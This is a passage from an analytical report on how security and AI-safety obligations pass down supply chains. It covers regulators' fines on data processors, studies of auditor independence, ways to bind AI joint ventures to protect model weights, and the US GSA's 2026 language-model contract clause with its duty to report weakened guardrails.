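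In March 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR. Advanced supplied software to the National Health Service and other care providers. In August 2022, ransomware attackers entered a subsidiary's systems through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication. They took the personal data of 79,404 people, including details of how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving care at home. The ICO had proposed a £6.09 million fine but reduced it after Advanced cooperated and agreed to settle.

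In October 2025 the ICO fined Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. The ICO imposed £6 million of that on Capita Pension Solutions, which processed data for hundreds of pension schemes. Capita had received a security alert within minutes but took 58 hours to isolate the affected device.

France's regulator examined the contracts more closely in 2022, when it fined the software supplier Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million after medical data on nearly 500,000 people leaked online. It faulted Dedalus for weak security, for contracts with laboratories that lacked the terms Article 28 requires, and for extracting more data than its customers had asked for.

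Regulators can also fine a customer for failing to supervise its supplier. In 2025 Poland's regulator fined McDonald's Polska nearly 17 million zloty after workers' data turned up in a publicly accessible directory. The supplier that handled the data for McDonald's was fined about 184,000 zloty.

Each of these cases began after a leak or an attack, while most of the American cases began with an employee's report. The rules probably explain much of the difference. The GDPR requires companies to report many breaches, so regulators hear about them, but it offers employees no share of the fine. The False Claims Act rewards employees for reporting a weakness before anyone exploits it.

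The fined companies also dealt directly with the controller or were the controller, and none was as far down a chain as Dogwood.

### Who pays the auditor

An audit can fail because the auditor doesn't want to find anything. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence of this, from a field experiment in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat.

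Gujarat required certain factories to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured the factory's pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different system, in which they chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

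Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, a common form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which faulty equipment can't easily explain. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

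The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the whole package worked. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Some of the lesson may also not transfer to computer security. Another technician can check a pollution reading by repeating it a few days later, but two competent security assessors may disagree about whether a control is adequate. The factories also had a regulator to fear, whereas an honest audit may change very little if a prime contractor has no realistic alternative to the supplier.

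*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied a setting closer to flow-downs. It analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits mostly checked suppliers against their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and child labour. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

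This study is much larger than the Gujarat one and covers private contracts, but its design is weaker. The researchers didn't decide who paid for each audit, and a factory that pays for its own may differ from others in ways the data don't record. They also had no second measurement to show how many violations an auditor missed. Even so, the findings are consistent with those from Gujarat, though the two studies used different methods on different continents.

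Under CMMC as designed, defence contractors would choose and pay the firms that assessed them, which is the arrangement both studies warn about. Cloud hosts do the same when they seek FedRAMP approval. The assessors' accreditation, and the threat of losing it, provide some protection. A paid assessor can also give a client very bad news, as MORSE's consultant did, but MORSE had asked for that report for its own use. An assessor is under more pressure when its certificate decides whether the client wins a contract.

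It would be safer for the customer to choose the assessor, pay a fee that suppliers can't influence, and have someone else repeat part of the work. Several customers of a large cloud host could share the cost. The Gujarat results suggest that repeat checks deserve at least as much attention as who pays the fee, since the experiment never tested the two changes separately.

### Below the first tier

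Better auditors won't help if audits don't reach the lower tiers of the supply chain. In *On the Riskiness of Lower-Tier Suppliers* (2018), Villena and Gioia studied the supply networks of three multinationals with strong reputations for environmental and social responsibility. They interviewed people at the multinationals, at nine top-tier suppliers and at 22 lower-tier suppliers, in countries including Mexico and China.

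The multinationals expected their direct suppliers to meet certain standards and to ask the same of their own suppliers, which is close to a flow-down. But the top-tier suppliers rarely paid much attention to the companies below them. Lower-tier suppliers often had poor practices and little expertise, and felt little pressure to improve. The multinationals generally didn't know who these lower-tier suppliers were.

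A sample of thirty-one suppliers is too small to show how common the problem is, and the researchers chose networks that would be informative rather than typical. But the multinationals they chose were trying hard, so indifference at the top is unlikely to explain the failure. The mechanism should also apply to security clauses, because a company in the middle of a chain bears the cost of supervising its suppliers while most of the benefit goes to a customer several contracts away.

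Small lapses also add up. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each company passes the clause on nine times in ten and that lapses are independent. The clause must pass through three contracts to reach a third-tier subcontractor, so it gets there in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73% of chains. If each subcontractor that receives the clause also obeys it nine times in ten, all three receive and obey it in only about 53% of chains.

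Real lapses probably cluster by prime contractor. A prime contractor whose standard template omits the clause will omit it from every chain it starts, while one with a good template may rarely omit it. The average can therefore look respectable even when some customers have no protection below the first tier. To find out whether it is protected, a customer would have to ask a few companies near the bottom of its own chains to show it their contracts.

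## How can a joint venture be made to carry its parents' obligations?

Checking every contract in a supply chain can miss a joint venture, because the venture may have no supply contract with its parents. Suppose Elm, an AI developer, sells a government access to its model and promises that no single person will be able to copy the weights. Elm and Fern, a telecoms company, then set up a joint venture called Grove. Grove runs Elm's model on its own machines and sells the service to banks. Elm owns 40% of Grove and appoints two of its five directors. Fern owns 60% and appoints the other three.

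Elm's promise doesn't bind Grove, which has signed nothing. The FAR's rule on transfers between affiliates doesn't bind Grove either, because Grove sells nothing to Elm. The banks may care more about price than about an unfamiliar security rule. Grove's directors generally owe their duties to Grove, so even the two Elm appointed can't simply put Elm's interests first. Fern bears most of the cost of anything Elm wants Grove to do.

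### Five ways to bind the venture

Elm could promise the government that it will "cause" Grove to comply. If a Grove engineer acting alone then copies the weights, the government can sue Elm, even if Elm did everything it could to prevent it. But the government has no claim against Grove, and Elm can keep the promise only if it controls Grove. Fern's three directors can outvote Elm's two, while a parent that owned all of Grove could replace the directors within days. Elm's lawyers may therefore weaken the promise to "reasonable efforts", or limit it to Elm's affiliates. Whether Grove is an affiliate depends on the definition. Some contracts require more than half the votes, while the FAR's test is whether one company controls the other or has the power to.

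Elm and Fern could instead put the rule in their joint venture agreement. Fern would then have to support it, and Elm could ask a court or arbitrator to enforce that duty. The agreement may also bind Grove itself. If Grove is a Delaware limited liability company, it is bound by its owners' agreement even if it never signs, but an ordinary corporation would usually need to sign. The government normally can't enforce the owners' agreement, and Elm and Fern can rewrite it together without telling anyone.

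A veto lets Elm block any Grove decision on a set list, even without a majority. Elm might list moving the weights to another host, giving a new group of staff access to them, or changing the security policy. However, Elm can't use a veto to make Grove buy a new security system. A veto also does little to prevent neglect, such as failing to update a server, because nobody puts that to a vote.

Elm can also write the rule into the model's licence, making Grove's right to run the model conditional on following it. Elm would enforce this condition as a supplier, so it wouldn't need a vote of Grove's board. The licence's wording affects which remedies Elm has if Grove breaks the rule. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeal court held that the terms of an open-source licence for model-railway software were conditions of the permission to copy. A user who ignored them could therefore be infringing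 copyright as well as breaking a contract, which can make it easier to get a court order. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, so a developer would be unwise to rely on copyright alone.

The licence is much stronger if the model stays on Elm's machines and Grove reaches it over the internet, because Elm can then cut Grove off in minutes. If Grove holds the weights, Elm needs Grove to delete them or a court to order their deletion. Cutting Grove off would also hurt the banks and reduce the value of Elm's own 40%, so Grove may not believe Elm would do it over a small violation. Smaller penalties, such as an extra audit or a delay in supplying the next version, would be more believable.

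Finally, Grove can make the same promise itself, either by becoming a party to the government's contract or by signing a short separate agreement. The government could then sue Grove directly, and Grove would still be bound if Elm sold its shares. Either document could also include a flow-down clause that covers Grove's suppliers. But Grove's signature doesn't bind Fern, and if Grove has few assets, the government may want a guarantee from both parents as well.

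### When the other owner objects

Suppose Grove has been running for a year under the original rule, which appears in the joint venture agreement, the licence and a separate agreement between Grove and the government. Elm now wants Grove to move the weights to specially protected machines. This would cost Grove $10 million a year, and Fern would in effect bear $6 million of that. Fern objects, and its three directors vote against the change.

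| Device | The original rule | The new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to "cause" compliance | Elm is liable if Grove breaks it | Elm can't deliver it |
| Joint venture agreement | Fern must still support it | Fern owes nothing unless the agreement lets Elm update the rule |
| Veto | Elm can block changes to a listed policy | No help |
| Licence condition | Elm can suspend the licence if Grove breaks it | Elm can attach it to the next version of the model |
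| Grove's signature | The government can still enforce it | Grove must agree again, and Fern's directors can refuse |

Only the licence still lets Elm press for the new requirement. Elm can't change the existing licence alone, but if it hasn't promised Grove future versions, it can refuse to supply the next one until Grove moves the weights. AI models become outdated quickly, so Fern may well give way. If Fern negotiated a right to every new version at the start, Elm loses this leverage too.

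Elm would do better to secure the right to update the rule before Grove exists, while Fern still needs the model. Fern could reasonably object that Elm might present a commercial demand as a safety measure and use it to put pressure on Grove. One compromise is to let Elm impose only requirements that it already follows in its own operations. Elm would then have to pay for any expensive rule before it could make Fern share the cost of the same rule at Grove.

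### Joint ventures in US federal contracting

When the government contracts with joint venturers, the codified FAR requires each participant to sign. If the participants haven't formed a separate company, each is generally liable for the whole contract, and the government can pursue whichever one has money. If they have formed one, that company is ordinarily the contractor, and its owners aren't liable for its debts unless they guarantee them.

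The Small Business Administration goes further and regulates the agreement between the owners. Its rules let a small firm team up with a larger mentor to bid for contracts reserved for small businesses, but their joint venture agreement must include certain terms. The small firm must manage the venture and name an employee responsible for performing the contract. If the venture is a separate company, the small firm must own at least 51% of it. The agreement must list the major equipment and other resources that each owner will supply, and it must oblige every owner to see that the work gets done, even if one of them withdraws.

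The owners must let the agency's officials inspect the venture's records, and the government can treat a breach of these rules as grounds for debarment. A venture set up as a separate company may employ administrators but not the people who perform the contract. The owners' staff do that work, typically under subcontracts that can carry ordinary flow-down clauses.

These rules exist mainly to stop large companies from using small ones as a front, but the method would suit other purposes. An agency buying an AI service from a venture could refuse to sign until the venture's owners had put specified security duties in their agreement with each other. This would solve Elm's problem with Fern, because Fern would have to accept the duties to win the contract. It would work only for ventures that want government business.

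The agency's rule on classified work is more directly about security. A joint venture can take a contract that requires a security clearance for its premises if the owner doing the secure work already holds one. For an AI venture, a customer could likewise place the strictest duties on whichever owner holds the model weights.

### Joint controllers under the GDPR

Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data, to agree openly on who will do what, particularly who will tell people how their data is used and who will answer their requests. They must make the essence of this agreement available to those people. But a person can exercise her rights against any of the controllers, whatever they have agreed. Under Article 82, she can also claim full compensation from any of them that shares responsibility for the harm.

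Whether a company is a joint controller depends on whether it helps to determine the processing of personal data, not on ownership. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to its page, although it had no shares in Facebook and received only anonymous statistics. The company had helped to determine the processing by setting up the page and choosing which audience statistics it wanted. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal. A year later, in a case about the online clothing shop Fashion ID, it held that a website with a Facebook "Like" button could be a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

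Elm could therefore be responsible alongside Grove if it helped decide what Grove did with the banks' customer data, but probably not if it only collected dividends. This rule would be sensible for an AI venture too, because it stops the owners from using a private agreement to send outsiders from one company to another. Without a statute, a customer could get a similar result only if both parents and the venture signed the contract and each accepted full liability.

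### AI ventures that deploy models

Developers formed several ventures in 2025 and 2026 to bring their models into other companies. The ownership of these ventures varies widely, and so does a developer's power to make them follow its rules.

OpenAI has the clearest control over the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it launched in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the company as "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI", with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators as partners. Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal, calls it a joint venture in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). The company's engineers work inside customers' organisations and connect OpenAI's models to their data, tools and business processes.

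OpenAI could believably promise to make this company follow its safety rules. The other investors could still resist a rule that cost them sales, especially since the investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses that might become customers. But Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% and have their profits capped. They should therefore worry less than ordinary shareholders about the cost of a safety measure, although somebody has to fund the guarantee. OpenAI's launch announcement contains no safety or security terms for the venture.

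Control is less clear at SB OAI Japan, originally to be named SB OpenAI Japan. OpenAI owns half and C Holdings owns the other half, according to SoftBank (2025). SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms company, owns 51% of C Holdings, and its parent, SoftBank Group, owns the other 49%. When it announced the plan, SoftBank Group (2025) said that SoftBank Corp. would consolidate the venture, meaning include it in its own accounts. Companies normally consolidate businesses they control, so OpenAI's half may not let it force a decision through.

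The venture launched in November 2025 to sell Crystal intelligence, which SoftBank Group (2025) described as a package combining OpenAI's latest products with services for Japanese companies. The original plan was for clients to train the system further on their own data, in their own computing environments, so any safety duty would have to pass through the venture to the client. OpenAI could impose such a duty through its supply terms, but neither those terms nor the joint venture agreement appears to be public. In February 2026 SoftBank (2026) said that the partners would improve the product's "quality, security and operational readiness" and aim for a rollout that year, but a customer couldn't enforce those aims.

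Anthropic's main deployment venture is Ode, a $1.5 billion company it set up with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Hellman & Friedman (2026) call Ode a standalone company in the July 2026 launch announcement and name six other investors, but don't give anyone's share. JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026) reported that each of the three lead partners was putting in roughly $300 million. If that is right, Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the money, though its share of the votes could be quite different.

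Ode builds systems for mid-sized businesses. Its engineers use Anthropic's Claude models where they can and rivals' models where they can't, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026). A condition in Anthropic's licence would probably not cover work done with rivals' models, whereas a promise signed by Ode could cover everything it builds. The venture would also join the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for consulting firms, according to *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026). Safety duties could also be written into the network's membership rules, but neither this announcement nor the launch announcement contains any for Ode.

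Ode also shows that a parent's governance stays with the parent. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document for its planned stock-market listing, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of its directors. Neither arrangement automatically applies to Ode's board. Ode's owners could write the same purpose into its charter, but the announcements don't mention any such provision.

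A second Anthropic venture may follow in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, describes a planned consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, based in London and Berlin. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) adds that it will be an independent company and should launch by the end of 2026. Anthropic would have the most bargaining power over safety terms before the launch.

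### AI ventures that build data centres

Stargate is the best-known AI infrastructure venture, but its exact ownership is unclear. When OpenAI announced it in January 2025, the first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was to be responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The announcement did not include ownership shares or terms for protecting model weights. OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for sites with different builders and owners, so a single joint venture agreement is unlikely to cover them all.

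At some sites OpenAI is only a tenant. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). It also received warrants in SB Energy worth an estimated $5.5 billion (The News International, *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO*, 2026). A warrant is a right to buy shares, and it normally gives the holder no vote until they buy them. SoftBank owns roughly 13% of OpenAI (Singh, *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*). That stake may give SoftBank some influence over OpenAI, but it doesn't give OpenAI any influence over SoftBank's data centres.

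OpenAI's best protection at the leased campus is therefore the lease, whose security terms don't appear to be public. A lease also tends to last when the owner's plans change, because a buyer of the site normally takes over the landlord's duties. That could matter here, since SoftBank Group lost 768 billion yen between April and September 2026, largely because of a review of its US data-centre plans, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers*.

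Anthropic is also a tenant in Theseus Infrastructure, which it announced in August 2026 with the asset manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Macquarie-managed funds and GIC will own the platform and provide most of the equity for each project, according to Macquarie (2026). Theseus will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. The partners haven't disclosed the size of the projects or the planned spending, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026). The announcement contains no security terms.

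It does contain one public commitment, that Anthropic will cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by the sites. Anthropic can keep that promise by itself, because it only has to pay. But Theseus will operate the buildings, so if Anthropic promised to control who could enter the rooms that hold its models, it would need Theseus to agree in the lease.

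## What does the US government's 2026 clause for language models pass down?

A large customer can demand terms that an AI developer's landlord or venture partner has no reason to offer. Since October 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, has had a clause with such terms for language models. It is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after the GSA's supplement to the FAR.

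The clause mainly protects government data, but it also requires contractors to report changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails. The GSA wrote three versions of it in 2026, and each covered a different set of companies.

| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered besides the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system, even indirectly | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do certain AI work and handle government data |
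| How the duties reach them | The contractor answers for them | A separate flow-down clause for each role | The contractor passes the clause down |
| Contractor's duty to supervise them | Responsible for their adherence | Due diligence | Best efforts in vetting and oversight |

### The March draft

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to any "service provider", its term for a company that has not signed the government's contract but supplies, runs or licenses the AI, whether itself or through others. Such companies "may or may not be subcontractors".

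Suppose an agency buys a chatbot from Alder. Alder builds it on Elm's model, which Elm runs on machines rented from Cedar. Elm would have been a service provider whatever its deal with Alder was called, so nobody would have needed to argue about whether selling access to a standard model makes a company a subcontractor.

The draft placed many duties on both the contractor and the service provider, such as keeping the agency's data separate from other customers' data, logging and limiting human access to it, and preserving evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident. But the draft did not require Alder to copy these duties into its contract with Elm, and because of privity, the clause alone would not have bound Elm.

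Instead, the draft made Alder responsible for Elm's compliance, much as the Pentagon makes a contractor "ensure" that its cloud host meets a security standard. Alder would have needed a flow-down clause to protect itself, and a small reseller might well have failed to get a large developer to agree to one. Alder also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider, so the agency would at least have known who was involved.

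The draft's most contentious term required the contractor to license the system to the government for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies". The government couldn't use this term to demand retraining or altered weights. JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* points out that a contractor using another vendor's AI would have had to secure these rights from that vendor, whatever its tier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar wording.

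So the same draft would have overridden some of a developer's restrictions and required a report when others became weaker. A flow-down clause can carry either kind of term because it passes down whatever the customer wants, and a government customer may want a model that refuses less.

### The June draft

The GSA published its second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft covers language models that process government data, rather than AI systems in general. It also replaces the "any lawful Government purpose" licence with one limited to the scope of the contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

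This time the GSA's draft included actual flow-down clauses, one for each of four roles: LLM developer, operator, integrator and service provider. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes requirements that run through the entire supply chain, including companies that might not be party to the prime contract. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the contractor had to exercise due diligence over all four roles and could show this through flow-downs or attestations.

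A developer knows how it trained the model, while an integrator knows which agency documents it has connected to the model, so it makes sense to use separate clauses to ask them for different things. But one company often fills several roles. Elm both develops and operates its model, so Alder would have had to work out which clauses applied to each part of Elm's work.

The draft also allowed companies in the supply chain to receive government data only if the applicable terms had been flowed down to them, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The Pentagon has a similar rule for suppliers that won't accept its cybersecurity clause. This is a practical way to enforce a flow-down because Alder controls the data and can withhold it, but it gives Alder no leverage over a developer that doesn't need the data.

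### The final version

The GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. On 28 September it issued the final clause as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use it immediately, before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that officers could also add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The GSA generally requires "appropriate consideration" for a change to an existing contract, meaning the contractor should get something in return (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

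The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, the GSA planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. The Schedule is a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products and services, so this step affects the clause's reach more than the effective date does.

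The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally doesn't apply to a model that Alder uses only internally.

#### Who receives it

The final version dropped the four roles. According to Wiley's summary, Alder has to pass the clause only to a company that meets two tests. The company must design, develop, deploy, or operate and monitor AI for the product being bought. It must also be a "subcontractor", which the clause defines as a supplier at any tier whose part in the contract involves processing, transmitting or otherwise handling government data.

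The table applies these tests to some ways of building Alder's chatbot.

| Arrangement | Does the company do listed AI work? | Does it handle government data? | Does the clause flow down to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm runs its model and Alder reaches it online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elm licenses the weights to Alder, which runs them | Yes | No | No |
| Elm supplies the model to Cedar, which runs it and keeps the data from Elm | Yes | No | No, but it does flow down to Cedar |
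| Cedar only rents machines to Alder | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| Birch tests the model on invented records | Yes | No | No |

The definition settles part of the old argument about whether cloud hosts are subcontractors. Handling the data for the contract is enough to make Cedar one, even though it sells standard services to everybody. But a host that only rents out machines can still argue that it doesn't operate the model. Will reports that the clause lets hosts and maintenance firms have government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Alder would be wise to put that limit into Cedar's contract whether or not Cedar counts as operating the model.

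Whether a firm must accept the clause also depends on what counts as government data. Suppose a monitoring firm sees only a log of how many requests each office made and when, without the prompts or answers. A sudden rush of requests from one office might reveal an investigation. A Lawfare article over the summer criticized the draft for relying on the phrase "government usage context" to settle such cases without defining it. The final version defines it as records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Records can meet that definition in combination even if no single one does, so a firm that holds only logs may need to accept the clause.

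#### What it requires

Alder must use best efforts to conduct due diligence when it chooses and oversees subcontractors, and it must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. It must demonstrate compliance through flow-downs, subcontractor attestations and records of its own checks. It must also give guidance and documentation to the agency where compliance depends on how the model is set up.

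"Best efforts" is a demanding standard, but it applies to how hard Alder tries rather than to the result. Under the March text, Alder would have answered for Elm's failure however carefully it had chosen Elm. Under the final text, Alder is still responsible for implementing the clause, but a thick file of questionnaires and signed attestations gives it a much better defence if Elm turns out to have lied. That file may not protect the agency's data, because a company's statements about its own security can be badly wrong, as the LOGZONE and MORSE cases show.

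The clause overrides conflicting contractor policies and commercial terms, including terms that users accept by clicking, so Alder's standard terms can't cancel the agency's rights. But it doesn't change Elm's contract with Alder. If Elm's terms let it train on customers' data and Alder has failed to change them, the agency can hold Alder to the clause, but Elm may still be acting within its contract.

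When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, copies and backups, and document the deletion in writing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary that quotes the final clause, advises buyers to agree on the format of that record before signing. If Elm fine-tuned a version of its model for the agency, Alder can't delete Elm's copy itself, so it needs Elm to promise to do so. The clause covers weights mainly to ensure that custom versions like this one are deleted. It isn't meant to protect Elm's original model, which may be worth far more but isn't the government's property.

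#### Exceptions for open models

Some of the clause's terms concern a model's origin, its ownership and foreign control over it. Alder needn't pass these terms down for open-source components or for a "fully open" model, whose architecture, weights, code and datasets anyone can inspect. The exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

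The distinction makes some sense because, if the training data and code are public, an agency can in principle look for tampering itself, and the developer's nationality matters less. Weights alone reveal much less about how someone made them. But few agencies could inspect a huge training set, so the exception may reward openness more than it improves security.

The exception covers only those terms. A company that runs a fully open model for Alder and handles the agency's records still has to accept the rest of the clause.

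### The duty to report weaker guardrails

Under the final clause, the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline covers changes that materially increase bias, worsen the model's performance or make its output less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found.

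This duty was in the March draft in almost the same form. It is the part of the clause that most resembles a safety commitment, because it concerns how the model behaves and not only where the data goes. It also applies when the model's name stays the same. Suppose Elm relaxes a filter so that its model refuses fewer legitimate chemistry questions, but the change also makes the model more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Elm might announce only that the model had become more helpful, but the agency should get an account of the danger.

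The clause doesn't forbid the change, though, or set a minimum level of safety. A developer's safety framework may promise to hold back a model that proves too dangerous, but under this clause the government may receive its first warning after its staff have begun using the weaker model.

#### Does the duty reach the developer?

Wiley's alert identifies only the open-model terms as ones Alder needn't pass down. On that reading, Alder must pass the seven-day duty to Elm, along with the rest of the clause, if Elm runs the model and handles government data.

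The duty falls on "the Contractor", as it did in March, when other notices fell on the contractor and the service provider together. If Alder copies the sentence into Elm's contract unchanged, Elm can argue that "the Contractor" still means Alder. Alder still has to decide whether Elm should report to Alder, the agency or both, and write that into the contract.

The choice affects how quickly the agency finds out. Suppose Elm relaxes the filter on 1 March and identifies the problem on 5 March. If Elm has seven days to report directly to the agency, its report is due by 12 March. If Elm instead has seven days to tell Alder, and Alder then has seven days to tell the agency, the agency may not find out until 19 March. Each further company in the chain can add another week.

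If Elm has no duty to report, the delay can be much longer. Alder might discover the change only in its own quarterly tests on 31 March, and would then have until 7 April to notify the agency. By then, the agency could have used the weakened model for 37 days without anybody missing a deadline, because the notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests the model may identify few changes, so it would rarely have to notify the agency.

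The clause explicitly allows for this dependence when a developer retires a model. Normally the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models together for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. If a third party controls the retirement, as Zava explains, the contractor need only pass on the news within five business days of hearing it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. The GSA evidently accepted that a reseller can't dictate a developer's timetable, and a reseller has no more control over the developer's guardrails.

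As a partial safeguard, the government may run its own automated tests of bias, truthfulness and safety on the system its staff use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. An agency that repeats the same dangerous requests every week could notice Elm's change before Alder does. But it would need a good set of tests and someone to read the results, and the clause provides neither.

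The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The new wording lets an agency act quickly when a contractor gives notice of a serious problem, but it may discourage notices, since a contractor that reports a doubtful case risks losing the work. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

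### The argument over reach

The final version is organised around an idea from Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes its own models. In a comment on the June draft, its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

This is right for data protection. If Alder runs Elm's model on its own servers and Elm never sees the records, Elm can't leak them or train on them. Requiring Elm to delete or segregate the data would create paperwork for Elm without protecting the agency.

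Other objections concerned what developers could know. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that a provider may have no contract with the prime contractor and may not realise it is serving a federal contract. The problem is most acute for open models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer may never learn who did. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the flow-down obligations for open-weight developers unworkable. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (ACT, 2026) asked the GSA to exclude open-model developers that don't host their models.

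These objections are strong when a developer publishes its weights and has no further involvement. Alder cannot negotiate with that developer for a promise, so a mandatory flow-down would in effect bar Alder from using the model. The objections are weaker when a developer sells its model, because Alder can tell Elm that the customer is a federal agency, and Elm can charge more or decline.

BSA, the software trade group that also objected to Europe's rules on long chains of processors, asked the GSA to move the boundary the other way, by limiting the clause to developers and exempting most service providers, because it thought they probably couldn't comply. BSA had a point that Nvidia's principle doesn't account for, even though trade groups naturally prefer rules that don't bind their own members. A company that only builds a product on Elm's model can't explain why Elm changed the model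 or what Elm's tests found.

The case for reaching the developer therefore rests on the guardrail duty and depends on how Elm supplies the model. If Elm runs the model online, it usually handles the data, so the clause already reaches it. If Alder holds a fixed copy of the weights, Elm can't weaken that copy remotely, and Alder needs information from Elm mainly when installing a new version.

The third arrangement in the table is the difficult one. Cedar runs Elm's model as a service and shields the agency's data from Elm. Elm keeps supplying new versions and holds most of the evidence about their safety, but because it sees no government data, it isn't a subcontractor under the clause. Shielding the data therefore protects the agency's privacy but also distances Elm from the agency's safety terms. Cedar must accept the duty to report, though it may know little more than what Elm publishes.

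The GSA could have used a different trigger for each duty. The deletion and segregation duties would apply to whoever handles the data, while the duty to report weaker guardrails would apply to whoever develops or changes the model under a commercial agreement. This would exclude open-model developers that have no agreement with anyone in the chain. It would also revive part of the June draft's approach, including its awkward questions about who fills which role, but for one duty instead of a whole set.

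### Terms with political content

The guardrail duty appears alongside terms that stem from a July 2025 executive order. The order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts turned those principles into contract terms. The March text named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models must not favour. The final version instead requires reasonable efforts to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Contractors must still supply documents tied to the principles on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

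Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports both relief and worry about the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the final version left less room for political misuse, but said an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that contractors could know what "ideological content" meant.

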